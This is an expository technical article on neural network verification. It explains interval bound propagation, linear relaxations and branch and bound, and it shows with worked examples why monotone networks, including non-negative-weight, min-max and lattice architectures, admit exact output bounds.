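# Monotone and cooperative structure in neural network verification

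## Bounding what a neural network can output

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, and testing covers only those tried, so the proof must work from the network's weights.

How hard it is to bound a network's output depends on the kind of function the network computes. A monotone function, one whose output never falls when its inputs rise, is easy to bound because its lowest value over a range of inputs occurs where every input is lowest, and its highest value where every input is highest. Cooperative systems are the counterpart among systems that change over time. In these systems, raising one state variable never lowers the rate of change of another. Most networks are not monotone, so bounding them requires general methods, which take more work.

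### Networks, boxes and queries

A feedforward ReLU network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies ReLU(v) = max(0, v) to every entry of the result, though the last layer usually omits the ReLU. Each entry is a neuron, which is active when its ReLU's input is positive and inactive otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active neurons, the network is an affine function, a matrix times the input plus a constant vector. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and its slope can change only where a neuron switches between active and inactive.

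A verification query consists of a network f, a set of inputs, and a property that f(x) should have for every x in the set. In practice, verifiers look for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output violates the property (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). If none exists, the property holds.

The most common input set is a box, in which each coordinate ranges over its own interval. A photograph in which every pixel may change by at most ε gives a box, and so does a set of sensor readings with known tolerances. For a classifier, the usual query is whether the correct class keeps the highest score throughout the box. The margin is the correct class's score minus another class's score, so the query is equivalent to whether the smallest margin over the box is positive. Many other queries also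 reduce to bounding a single number from below.

Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) studies this problem in the following form: given linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, does some allowed input produce an allowed output? The paper repairs gaps in earlier proofs of NP-completeness. The problem is in NP because, once we guess which ReLUs are active, what remains is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The hard part is choosing which ReLUs are active, so the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded.

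The other half of the proof builds logical formulas out of neurons. On the values 0 and 1, the expression 1 − x acts as "not" and 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) acts as a three-way "or", so a network can encode 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of satisfying a formula made of three-variable clauses. Sälzer and Lange found that the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and biases may take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). These are worst-case results over whole classes of networks. The same query may be easy for narrower classes, such as those that exclude decreasing functions like the "not" used in this proof.

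Because of this difficulty, verification methods are either complete or incomplete. Complete methods can decide any query, given enough time. Incomplete methods compute bounds quickly, but the bounds may be loose. A sound incomplete method produces an over-approximation, an interval that contains every output the network can produce on the box and perhaps some values it cannot. If the whole interval satisfies the property, so does the network. Otherwise the method returns "unknown", because the network may not be able to produce the values that violate the property. Bounds are exact when the function attains them on the box.

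### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest sound method in wide use is interval bound propagation, or IBP, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron from the bounds of the layer before. Write a box as a centre m and a radius r, where r lists half the width of each interval. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the rules as follows:

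- A linear layer Wx + b turns centre m into Wm + b and radius r into |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value.
- A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

The first rule takes absolute values because input j can move by at most r_j in either direction, which shifts output i by at most |W_ij| r_j, and in the worst case all these shifts have the same sign. The second rule works because ReLU never decreases, so its minimum and maximum over an interval occur at the endpoints. Both rules are exact when each neuron and each layer is considered separately.

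IBP's bounds become loose when layers are composed. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a two-neuron example. Let x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], and let y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2. Both neurons range over [−2, 2]. Their sum is 2x1, which also stays in [−2, 2], but IBP adds the two intervals and gets [−4, 4]. The neurons cannot both equal 2, because y1 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1 and y2 only when x2 = −1, but IBP treats their intervals as independent. More generally, the true radius for two consecutive linear layers depends on |W2W1|, in which terms of opposite sign cancel, while IBP uses |W2||W1|, which takes absolute values first and so prevents cancellation.

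The excess can prevent IBP from certifying a robust classifier. In an example from Mao and colleagues, the wrong class's score minus the right one's is at most −0.3 on the box, so the classifier is robust there, but IBP gives an upper bound of 0.6 and cannot certify it. The excess grows with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a more precise bounding method across two graphics processors and had to use IBP for some of the intermediate bounds. On a two-layer digit classifier, this changed the final bounds by no more than rounding error, but it changed them by about 4 to 6 on a four-layer classifier and by more than 700 on a six-layer one.

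IBP is still important because engineers can train networks to suit it. Certified training optimises a network for guarantees that are easy to prove, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best current methods rely on IBP despite its loose bounds. Mao and colleagues found that such training tightens the network's IBP bounds. However, networks trained this way are far less accurate on ordinary inputs than conventionally trained ones.

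### A network small enough to do by hand

Take two inputs, each in [0, 1], and the network

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − c·ReLU(x1 − x2),

where c is a positive constant. It has two hidden neurons and one output.

For IBP, the input box has centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius (0.5, 0.5). The first neuron's input has centre 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives [1, 3]. The second neuron's input has centre 0 and radius 1, which gives [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, the intervals are [1, 3] and [0, 1], with centres 2 and 0.5 and radii 1 and 0.5. The output weights are 1 and −c, so the output has centre 2 − 0.5c and radius 1 + 0.5c. Its interval is therefore [1 − c, 3], which is [0, 3] for c = 1 and [−0.5, 3] for c = 1.5.

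The true range takes a little more thought. The first neuron is active everywhere on the box, so only the second can switch.

- Where x1 ≤ x2, the second neuron outputs zero and f = x1 + x2 + 1, which runs from 1 to 3.
- Where x1 ≥ x2, f = 1 + (1 − c)x1 + (1 + c)x2. An affine function takes its extremes over a triangle at the triangle's corners, here (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), where f equals 1, 2 − c and 3.

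For c = 1 the true range is therefore [1, 3], and for c = 1.5 it is [0.5, 3].

IBP's upper bound is exact, but its lower bound is too low by exactly 1 for both c = 1 and c = 1.5. Reaching that lower bound would require both neurons to output 1 at the same input, but the first does so only at (0,0) and the second only at (1,0). For c = 1.5, the minimum of f on the box is 0.5, so f stays positive, but IBP's lower bound is −0.5, so it returns "unknown" when checking whether f is positive.

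### Linear relaxations and today's verifiers

A tighter family of methods bounds each neuron by straight lines in place of constants. Its best-known members are CROWN and DeepPoly, which Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, describe as mathematically identical. When a ReLU's input v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the method uses

λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l),

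with a slope λ between 0 and 1 for the lower line. Substituting these lines backwards through the layers yields a bound on the output that is linear in the original inputs, and terms in the same input can then cancel. In the worked example, l = −1 and u = 1 give ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Hence f ≥ (1 − c/2)(1 + x1) + (1 + c/2)x2, which is smallest at (0,0), where it equals 1 − c/2. With λ = 0 the upper bound is x1 + x2 + 1, which is at most 3.

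| c | True range | IBP | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1, 3] | [0, 3] | [0.5, 3] |
| 1.5 | [0.5, 3] | [−0.5, 3] | [0.25, 3] |

The relaxation now proves that f is positive for c = 1.5. It is still not exact, and no choice of λ would help, since the lower bound on f depends on the upper line.

Complete verifiers close such gaps with branch and bound, which splits the query into cases and bounds each one separately. Here it is enough to split on whether the second neuron is active. If it is inactive, f is at least 1. If it is active, f = 1 + (1 − c)x1 + (1 + c)x2, which is at least 1 for c = 1 and at least 0.5 for c = 1.5. The smaller of the two bounds is the true minimum. A large network may have thousands of neurons that could be active or inactive, so an efficient verifier has to settle the query after splitting on few of them.

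Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The tool combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its results suggest that parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty. It solved all 18 queries on VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those queries let only a single pixel change. On much smaller classifiers for the CIFAR-100 image set, it solved 80%. It solved 63% on a set of certified-training networks, where the queries were chosen to include ones the same tool had previously failed to solve.

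Results on ACAS Xu in the same contest indicate how much splitting adds. ACAS Xu is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Three tools solved all 186 of its queries. A deliberately simple baseline, which searched for counterexamples and then tried linear relaxations without splitting, solved 49.5% and proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

Verifiers cannot yet bound the output of a whole large language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verifiers to parts of GPT-2 and several newer models, one layer at a time, because the tools "do not scale yet to the full model". Combining the layers' guarantees into one for the whole model would require each layer's output set to fit inside the input set assumed for the next, but the input sets they used were still too small.

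### Order and monotone functions

To say that an input "rises", we need a way to compare vectors. In the componentwise order, x is below y, written x ≤ y, if every coordinate of x is at most the same coordinate of y. For example, (0, 0.3) is below (0.5, 0.3). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are not comparable because each is larger in one coordinate, so monotonicity does not constrain how a function's outputs at these two points compare.

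A function f is monotone if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y), where both inequalities are componentwise. Monotone here means nondecreasing, so f may be constant in places, though calculus textbooks often call decreasing functions monotone too. A function may also be monotone in only some of its inputs, in which case the condition applies when those inputs change and the others stay fixed.

A differentiable function on a box is monotone exactly when its Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives with one row per output and one column per input, has no negative entry anywhere in the box. If x and y are points in the box with x ≤ y, the straight line from x to y stays inside the box, and the output changes along it at the rate J·(y − x). Every entry of y − x is zero or positive, so if J has no negative entry, no output can fall along the way. Conversely, if an entry is negative at some point, raising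 that input slightly lowers that output. A ReLU network has no derivative on the creases where its linear pieces meet, but the creases have no volume and the network is continuous, so it is enough to check the Jacobian everywhere else.

In the worked example, the derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 are 1 and 1 where x1 < x2, and 1 − c and 1 + c where x1 > x2. The network is therefore monotone for c = 1 but not for c = 1.5, where the derivative with respect to x1 can be −0.5. It is monotone in x2 in both cases. For c = 1, f equals 1 + x2 + min(x1, x2) on this box, so raising either input never lowers the output. Baader and colleagues call the exact analysis of monotone functions on boxes trivial, and for c = 1 the values f(0,0) = 1 and f(1,1) = 3 give the true range. Yet IBP gave [0, 3], because its precision depends on the particular weights that compute the function, one of which is negative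 here, while monotonicity depends only on the function itself.

One use of the word needs separating from all this. In optimisation, a monotone operator is a map F from vectors to vectors of the same length for which the inner product of F(x) − F(y) with x − y is never negative. "Monotone operator" networks, whose output solves a fixed-point equation, use a condition of this kind to ensure that the equation has exactly one solution. For functions of one variable the two meanings coincide. In two dimensions they come apart:

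- F(x1, x2) = (x1 − x2, x1 + x2) is a monotone operator, because the inner product works out to the squared distance between the two points. But raising x2 lowers its first output, so it does not preserve the componentwise order.
- G(x1, x2) = (x2, x1), which swaps its inputs, preserves the order. It is not a monotone operator: for the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) the inner product is −2.

Despite its name, a monotone operator network is not guaranteed to preserve order, so its lowest and highest outputs over a box of inputs may occur anywhere in the box.

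## Why monotone networks have exact bounds

A box has a lower corner l, where every coordinate is at its minimum, and an upper corner u, where every coordinate is at its maximum. Every point x in the box satisfies l ≤ x ≤ u, so a monotone function f satisfies f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u). The bounds [f(l), f(u)] are exact because l and u belong to the box, so f attains both. A ReLU network is also continuous, so a single output takes every value in between. If the network has several outputs, the same two evaluations give exact bounds on each.

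Evaluating the network at the two corners takes about as much computation as IBP, which also computes two numbers per neuron, but it can answer queries that may need branch and bound on a general network. To decide whether f stays positive on the box, we only need to compute f(l). Either f(l) is positive and so is f on the whole box, or l is a counterexample, so the check never returns "unknown". If the output decreases as an input increases, we swap the ends of that input's interval when choosing the corners.

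The proof does not involve the weights, so it covers the worked example with c = 1 despite the negative output weight. On the original box, only IBP's lower bound was loose, but on smaller boxes both bounds can be loose. Let x1 range over [0.5, 1] and x2 over [0, 0.5]. Neither neuron's input goes below zero, so f is 1 + 2x2, and evaluating it at the corners gives the exact bounds [1, 2]. IBP gives [1.5, 2.5] and [0, 1] for the two neurons and [0.5, 2.5] for the output.

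For c = 1.5 the corner values on the original box are also 1 and 3, but the true minimum is 0.5, at (1,0). Corner values can therefore give false bounds, which are worse than loose ones, unless the function has been proved monotone. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone in a given input is co-NP-complete, so it is as hard as proving that a network has no counterexample. The proof constructs a network g from a 3-SAT formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is zero everywhere, and if it is satisfiable, g reaches 1 somewhere. Wurm adds an input t in [0, 1] and outputs ReLU(g(z) − t). If g is zero everywhere, the output is zero for every t, so the network is monotone in t. If g is positive at some z, raising t from 0 lowers the output there. A fast test for monotonicity could therefore be used to solve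 3-SAT quickly. Wurm regards architectures that are monotone by construction as a reasonable response, because they replace this check with a condition on how the network is written down.

### When interval bound propagation is exact

One such condition depends on the signs of the weights. A path runs from an input to an output along non-zero weights, and its sign is the product of those weights' signs. A network has sign agreement if, for each input and output, all paths between them have the same sign. Sign agreement also makes IBP's bounds on every output exact, on every box.

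To prove this, fix one output and let s_i be the common sign of the paths from input i. Let T be the corner of the box where input i is at its upper end if s_i is positive and at its lower end if s_i is negative, and let B be the opposite corner. Let v be any neuron on a path from some input i to the output. All paths from v to the output must have the same sign, since attaching any of them to the same path from i to v gives a complete path of sign s_i. We call v "positive" or "negative" according to that sign. We claim that a positive neuron reaches its IBP upper bound at T and its lower bound at B, and that a negative neuron reaches its upper bound at B and its lower bound at T.

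We chose T and B so that every positive input is at its upper bound at T and its lower bound at B, and every negative input is the reverse. Suppose the same holds for all neurons up to some layer, and let v be a positive neuron in the next one. IBP computes the upper bound for v from the upper bounds of the neurons that feed v through positive weights and the lower bounds of those that feed it through negative weights. The former neurons are positive and the latter negative, so all these bounds are reached at T, and v reaches its upper bound there too. The other cases follow by exchanging corners. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to a neuron's bounds gives the bounds on its output, which are reached at the same corners. The same is true of any other activation function that never decreases. At the last layer, IBP's two bounds are therefore the values of the output at B and T.

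Non-negative ReLU networks pass this test because all their paths are positive. T is then the upper corner and B the lower one, so IBP returns exactly f(l) and f(u). A layer with no positive weights flips the sign of every path, if no connection skips the layer. If a network has an even number of such layers and non-negative weights elsewhere, all its paths are positive and it is monotone. With an odd number, the network is decreasing in every input, and IBP is still exact. Biases may have any sign, since they shift both bounds equally.

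Baader and colleagues use two negative layers in this way to build a ramp. In its simplest form, 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), the ramp clips x to [0, 1]. For x in [−1, 2], IBP computes [0, 2] after the inner ReLU, [0, 1] after the outer one and [0, 1] for the output, which is exact. They add up ramps to obtain every monotone piecewise linear function of one variable, with exact IBP bounds.

The worked example fails the test because the paths from x1 have opposite signs. The path through the first neuron has weights 1 and 1, so it is positive, and the path through the second has weights 1 and −c, so it is negative. This conflict made IBP's lower bound too low. The paths from x2 agree in sign, since the weights −1 and −c have a positive product. Rewriting the weights does not always help. Baader and colleagues prove that no ReLU network that computes the monotone function max(x1, x2) has exact IBP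 bounds on every box.

IBP can be exact on a particular box without sign agreement. If x1 ranges over [0, 0.4] and x2 over [0.5, 1], the second neuron is always inactive, so its paths do not affect the output, and IBP gives the true range, [1.5, 2.4]. Two linear layers with no ReLU between them have no inactive neurons, and Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact on every box for such a network if and only if sign agreement holds.

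They also work out how restrictive the condition is. Such a network with d inputs and d outputs has d² choices of whether an output rises or falls with an input. If no weight is zero and the product of the two weight matrices has no zero entries, sign agreement leaves only 2d − 1 of those choices free. For d = 100, that is 199 out of 10,000. Random weights are far from meeting the condition. With Gaussian weights and 500 hidden neurons, the average true radius is about 5.6% of the average IBP radius, and the ratio shrinks exponentially with depth.

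### Penalising negative weights

If signs matter this much, training could favour weights of one sign. Lin, Ivanov and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *T4V*, short for "training for verification". They proved that, in the linear case, propagating intervals matrix by matrix gives the same result as multiplying the matrices first when each matrix has entries of only one sign. In their example with mixed signs, propagating through two small linear layers makes the interval 3.5 times too wide.

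They thought forbidding negative weights outright was too limiting, so they added a penalty to the training loss that counts negative weights nine times as heavily as positive ones. They then tested the networks on the correctly classified images from a random sample of 200, using a verifier that combines interval analysis, linear programming, and branch and bound. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the verifier had 60 seconds per image. It finished a larger share of queries as the penalty increased, up to 90% for networks with two hidden layers. Accuracy fell somewhat, and fell more for a network with five hidden layers. Results on the colour images of CIFAR-10 followed the same trend but varied more between training runs.

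A query can finish by finding a counterexample, so a network could have scored well just because it was easy to fool. Lin and colleagues checked for this by attacking 1,000 images per network. Adding the penalty to ordinary training made the networks more robust to attack. When they added it to training that already included an IBP loss, the MNIST networks became easier to verify but lost some accuracy and robustness.

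The experiments do not isolate the effect of the weights' signs. The penalty also shrinks positive weights, and the comparison networks had no weight penalty, so smaller weights may account for part of the gain. Negative weights ended up close to zero but did not disappear, so these networks lack the exactness guarantee of networks with only non-negative weights.

### Monotone components inside a larger network

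A network that is not monotone as a whole may contain a monotone part. The verifier can treat that part as a single unit by bounding its inputs with a box, evaluating it at the box's lower and upper corners, and passing on the resulting intervals. These intervals form the smallest box that contains the part's outputs for inputs in the first box, even if applying IBP to each neuron inside the part would give loose bounds.

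These bounds are exact for the box of inputs that the part receives, but some points in that box may never occur. Suppose a monotone part adds two numbers, and earlier layers supply it with x and 1 − x for x in [0, 1]. The sum is always 1, but the input box is the unit square, whose corners give bounds of [0, 2]. Two monotone parts in sequence avoid this problem because the first part's outputs at the lower and upper corners of its input box are the lower and upper corners of the second part's input box, so the network reaches both.

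Bounds also lose precision when a monotone part's output is combined with other quantities that depend on the same inputs. For example, suppose a larger network uses the worked example with c = 1 as its monotone part and computes h = f − x2. Since f = 1 + x2 + min(x1, x2) on the box, h is 1 + min(x1, x2), which ranges over [1, 2].

| Method | Bounds on h |
|---|---|
| IBP through every neuron | [−1, 3] |
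| f as one unit, then subtract x2 | [0, 3] |
| Linear relaxation | [0.5, 2] |
| h as one monotone function | [1, 2] |

Treating f as a unit gives tighter bounds than IBP, but the interval [1, 3] loses the information that f rises with x2. The linear relaxation is looser on f alone, where its lower bound is 0.5 instead of the exact 1, but tighter on h because it keeps x2 as a variable and can cancel it. A verifier can compute both sets of bounds and keep the tighter one at each end. In this case h is itself monotone, so treating all of h as a unit gives its exact range. It helps to make each unit as large as can be proved monotone.

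### When only some inputs are monotone

If f is monotone in some inputs and not in others, the corner argument still applies to the monotone ones. For any values of the other inputs, the output is lowest when every monotone input is at its lower end. The minimum over the box can therefore be found by fixing the monotone inputs at their lower ends and searching over the others. The maximum requires a second search, with the monotone inputs fixed at their upper ends. The fixed inputs can be absorbed into the biases, so each search is over the inputs of a smaller ordinary ReLU network.

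With c = 1.5 the worked example is monotone in x2 only. Setting x2 = 0 leaves 1 − 0.5x1, whose minimum is 0.5 at x1 = 1. Setting x2 = 1 leaves x1 + 2, whose maximum is 3. These two one-dimensional searches give the exact range [0.5, 3], which neither IBP nor the linear relaxation produced.

Monotonicity can greatly reduce the work of exact verification. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, consider a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer. It has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces, and an exact verifier can enumerate them all. With 20 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, this bound is of order 10^40. If the network is monotone in 18 of the inputs, only the other two vary in each of the two searches, and the bound drops to order 10^4.

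The remaining input variables can still make verification slow. Froese and colleagues study whether a ReLU network gives a positive output at any point. They show that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, the running time of any algorithm must include the network's size raised to a power that depends on d, even with one hidden layer. If depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard with a single input variable. These results also apply to partly monotone networks in the worst case, because a network is monotone in any variable it ignores.

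### Comparing two monotone scores

A classifier's robustness depends on the margins between its scores, and exact bounds on each score do not give exact bounds on those margins. If two scores both rise with an input, their difference may rise or fall.

The worked example with c = 1.5 already shows the problem. Its derivative with respect to x1 can be −0.5, and adding 0.5(x1 + x2) cancels this. Consider a classifier with these two scores:

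- p = f + 0.5(x1 + x2), which is monotone and ranges over [1, 4];
- q = 0.5(x1 + x2), which is monotone and ranges over [0, 1].

The margin p − q equals f, which is not monotone and is never below 0.5, so the first class always has the higher score. But the exact ranges of p and q only guarantee a margin of at least 1 − 1 = 0, which does not rule out a tie.

The same construction works for any ReLU network f. Where the derivative with respect to an input exists, it is a sum of products of weights along active paths, so it is at least minus the sum of the absolute values of these products over all paths from that input. If λ is at least as large as that sum for every input, then f + λΣx_i and λΣx_i are both monotone, and their difference is f. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) uses the same added term in its architecture. It adds λ times the sum of the chosen inputs to a network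 whose slopes are at most λ in size, which makes the result monotone in those inputs.

Computing a suitable λ takes one pass through the weights, and carrying the sum through the network takes one extra neuron per layer. Checking whether f is positive on a box therefore reduces, with little extra computation, to comparing two monotone networks. Conversely, the margin between two ReLU networks is itself a ReLU network, so comparing two monotone networks is exactly as hard, in the worst case, as verifying an arbitrary ReLU network.

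Wurm's network g gives an explicit hard case. It takes one number per logical variable and checks a 3-SAT formula with m clauses. It converts each literal (a variable or its negation) to a number between 0 and 1, then adds up the three literals in each clause and caps the sum at 1. For inputs of 0 and 1, the total over all clauses is the number of satisfied clauses, and no other input gives a larger total than the 0–1 point it rounds to. The network then subtracts m − 1 from the total and applies a ReLU. Every slope of g is at most 6m in absolute value, so with λ = 6m the scores 0.5 − g + λΣx_i and λΣx_i are both monotone on the unit box. The first score is larger everywhere on the box exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

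The same argument appears in optimisation theory. Zhang, Qian and Huang (2012), in *Monotonic Optimization in Communication and Networking Systems*, point out that every polynomial with non-negative variables is a difference of two increasing functions. The first contains the terms with positive coefficients, and the second contains the terms with negative coefficients, with their signs reversed. Being a difference of increasing functions is therefore a very weak condition.

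It still yields a bound, because p − q on a box is at least p(l) − q(u), with the two functions evaluated at opposite corners. Chiba, Kuno and Sano (2018) use this bound in a branch-and-bound algorithm in *A polynomial-time approximation scheme for monotonic optimization over the unit simplex*. They find it easy to compute but too weak on its own, so they tighten it with smaller boxes. In the example, halving each input's range gives four boxes with lower bounds of 0.5, 1, 0.25 and 1.5. All four are positive, which proves that the first class always wins. But halving every range produces 2^n boxes for n inputs, and the hardness result rules out a method that is always fast, unless P = NP.

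A classifier that compares one monotone score with a fixed threshold avoids the difficulty because its margin is the score minus a constant. A credit model that approves applicants above a cut-off is an example.

### Input sets that are not boxes

The corner argument needs an input set with a lowest and a highest point. Every box has both, and so do some other sets, such as the triangle 0 ≤ x1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, where the values at those two points are still exact bounds. A ball contains neither the lowest nor the highest corner of the box around it. The values at those corners still bound the function on the ball, but the bounds may be loose.

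The unit simplex, the set of non-negative vectors whose coordinates add up to 1, is worse still. No two of its points are comparable, since raising one coordinate means lowering another, so monotonicity does not constrain the function's values there. With c = 1, the worked example ranges over [1, 2] on the line x1 + x2 = 1, while the corners of the enclosing box give [1, 3]. The construction used for margins applies again. Since Σx_i = 1 on the simplex, the monotone network f + λΣx_i equals f + λ there, so minimising a monotone network is as hard as minimising an arbitrary network f. In a classical example given by Chiba and colleagues, the NP-hard problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, meaning the largest set of points that are all joined to one another, reduces to minimising one increasing quadratic function over the simplex.

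Monotonicity can still narrow the search for a maximum on sets where some points are comparable. Zhang and colleagues explain that once we know the value of an increasing function at one allowed point, we can ignore every point below it. Their algorithm covers the allowed set with a union of boxes that share a lower corner, evaluates the function at the upper corners, and trims the boxes until the bound is close enough.

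## Networks that are monotone by construction

Some architectures compute a monotone function for any parameter values, so they need no monotonicity check. Researchers have proposed many of them since the early 1990s, often to fix a weakness in an earlier one. Corner evaluation gives exact bounds for all of these architectures. IBP is exact for some and loose for others, which matters because standard verifiers run IBP without checking whether the network is monotone.

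### Non-negative weights

Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, trace the oldest design to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang. In this design, all weights except the biases are non-negative and the activation functions never decrease, so every layer preserves the componentwise order. Gradient descent could push a weight below zero, so implementations usually compute each weight from an unconstrained parameter z, for example as |z|, z² or e^z. If the output should decrease as an input increases, the first layer's weights on that input are non-positive. An unconstrained input's first-layer weights may have either sign, but the weights in later layers stay non-negative. All paths from a constrained input to the output have the same sign, so interval bound propagation (IBP) is exact on any box in which only constrained inputs vary.

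With ReLU activations, a fully non-negative network is also convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. The inputs are convex functions, and each layer preserves convexity. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying ReLU to a convex function g gives max(0, g), which is convex because it is the larger of two convex functions.

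Many monotone functions are not convex. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2024) gives the example of √x on [0, 1], from which every non-negative ReLU network differs by at least 1/8 at some point. Suppose a convex function N stays within e of √x. Convexity gives N(1/4) ≤ (3/4)N(0) + (1/4)N(1). The left side is at least 1/2 − e, and the right side is at most (3/4)e + (1/4)(1 + e) = 1/4 + e, so e is at least 1/8. The line x + 1/8 achieves this error, and extra neurons or layers cannot reduce it.

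The worked example with c = 1 is also not convex. It equals 2 at (0,1), 1 at (1,0) and 2 at their midpoint (0.5,0.5), where a convex function with the same endpoint values would be at most 1.5. Non-negative ReLU networks are convex, so every one of them has an error of at least 1/4 somewhere. The error of 0.75 + 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 never exceeds 1/4.

Bounded activations such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, are not convex, so they avoid this limit. Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that sigmoid networks with non-negative weights and at most as many hidden layers as inputs can approximate any continuous monotone function. However, these networks are hard to train.

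### Min-max networks

A minimum of increasing functions can bend downwards where a convex function cannot. Sill (1998), in *Monotonic Networks*, divides linear units into groups, takes the maximum within each group, and then takes the minimum over the groups:

y(x) = min_k max_j (w_kj · x − t_kj).

Every weight is e^z for a free parameter z, and is therefore positive, so each linear unit increases with every input. The network's output y is formed by taking maxima and minima of these units. Maxima and minima of increasing functions are increasing, so y is monotone.

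Sill proved that this form can approximate any continuous monotone function m with bounded slopes on the unit box. The proof lays a grid of spacing δ over the box and gives each grid point s its own group. The group contains the constant m(s) and one plane per coordinate, which equals m(s) at s and rises steeply enough along that coordinate to exceed the maximum of m over the box within a distance δ. For any input x, let s⁻ and s⁺ be the grid points just below and just above it. The group for s⁺ outputs m(s⁺). Any group whose grid point is at or above s⁻ outputs at least m(s⁻), and all remaining groups output at least the maximum of m. The network's output therefore lies between m(s⁻) and m(s⁺), as does m(x), and the gap between these bounds shrinks with δ.

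Sill also tested the design on 196 corporate bonds, predicting each bond's rating from ten financial ratios. Over 200 random splits of the data, the best min-max network had an average squared test error of 3.43, compared with 4.09 for a linear model. Ordinary networks reached 3.77 at best, and only with early stopping on a validation set. Without early stopping, they overfitted and did worse than the linear model.

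IBP is exact for min-max networks if the verifier treats each maximum and minimum as a single operation, because every unit reaches its lower bound at the lower corner of the box and its upper bound at the upper corner. On the unit box, the worked example with c = 1 equals min(1 + x1 + x2, 1 + 2x2), which is a min-max network with one unit per group if we allow a zero weight. Both units range over [1, 3], so IBP gives the exact output bounds, [1, 3]. It gave [0, 3] for the ReLU version of the same function. A verifier that rewrites max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b) loses this guarantee of exactness. By the theorem of Baader and colleagues, no other ReLU encoding of the maximum is exact on every box either.

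Min-max networks also have a closed-form inverse along any single input u, so a verifier can compute exactly where the output crosses a threshold L as u varies. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) gives the formula. With the other inputs fixed, each unit is a line a_kj + w_kj u, which reaches L at u = (L − a_kj)/w_kj. As u increases, a group reaches L when its first unit does, and the network reaches L when its last group does, so the output reaches L at u = max_k min_j (L − a_kj)/w_kj.

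Training is the weak point. At any input only one linear unit determines the output, so only that unit receives a gradient. Igel (2024), in *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, found that only a small fraction of the units were active on test data after training. In one example, which predicted a tree's wood mass from the area of its crown, the network collapsed to a straight line. Igel replaces the maximum with

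LSE_β(v1, …, vn) = (1/β) ln(e^(βv1) + … + e^(βvn)),

which exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(n)/β, and replaces the minimum with the same formula using −β. Both functions rise strictly with every argument, so the network stays monotone and every unit receives some gradient. The parameter β is learned along with the weights. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) smooths the two operations with power means instead, which amounts to using the same formula on logarithms.

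IBP remains exact if the verifier evaluates each LSE as one increasing function. Implementations often subtract the largest argument first to avoid overflow, and interval analysis gives loose bounds if it treats this subtraction as a separate step. Smoothing also removes the closed-form inverse, so finding a threshold requires a numerical search. Other designs keep the minimum and maximum. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses one of these, Max-Monotone Networks, for safety certificates.

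### Lattices

A lattice is a look-up table that interpolates between its entries. With two inputs in [0, 1] and one entry per corner, it computes

f(x1, x2) = θ00(1 − x1)(1 − x2) + θ10 x1(1 − x2) + θ01(1 − x1)x2 + θ11 x1x2.

*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) shows that monotonicity depends only on comparisons between neighbouring table entries. With two inputs, f is non-decreasing in x1 exactly when θ10 ≥ θ00 and θ11 ≥ θ01. The condition is necessary because the entries are the values of f at the corners, and sufficient because the slope in x1 is a weighted average of θ10 − θ00 and θ11 − θ01. With D inputs, the table has 2^D entries, and monotonicity in every input requires D·2^(D−1) inequalities. For 20 inputs, that is about a million entries and ten million inequalities.

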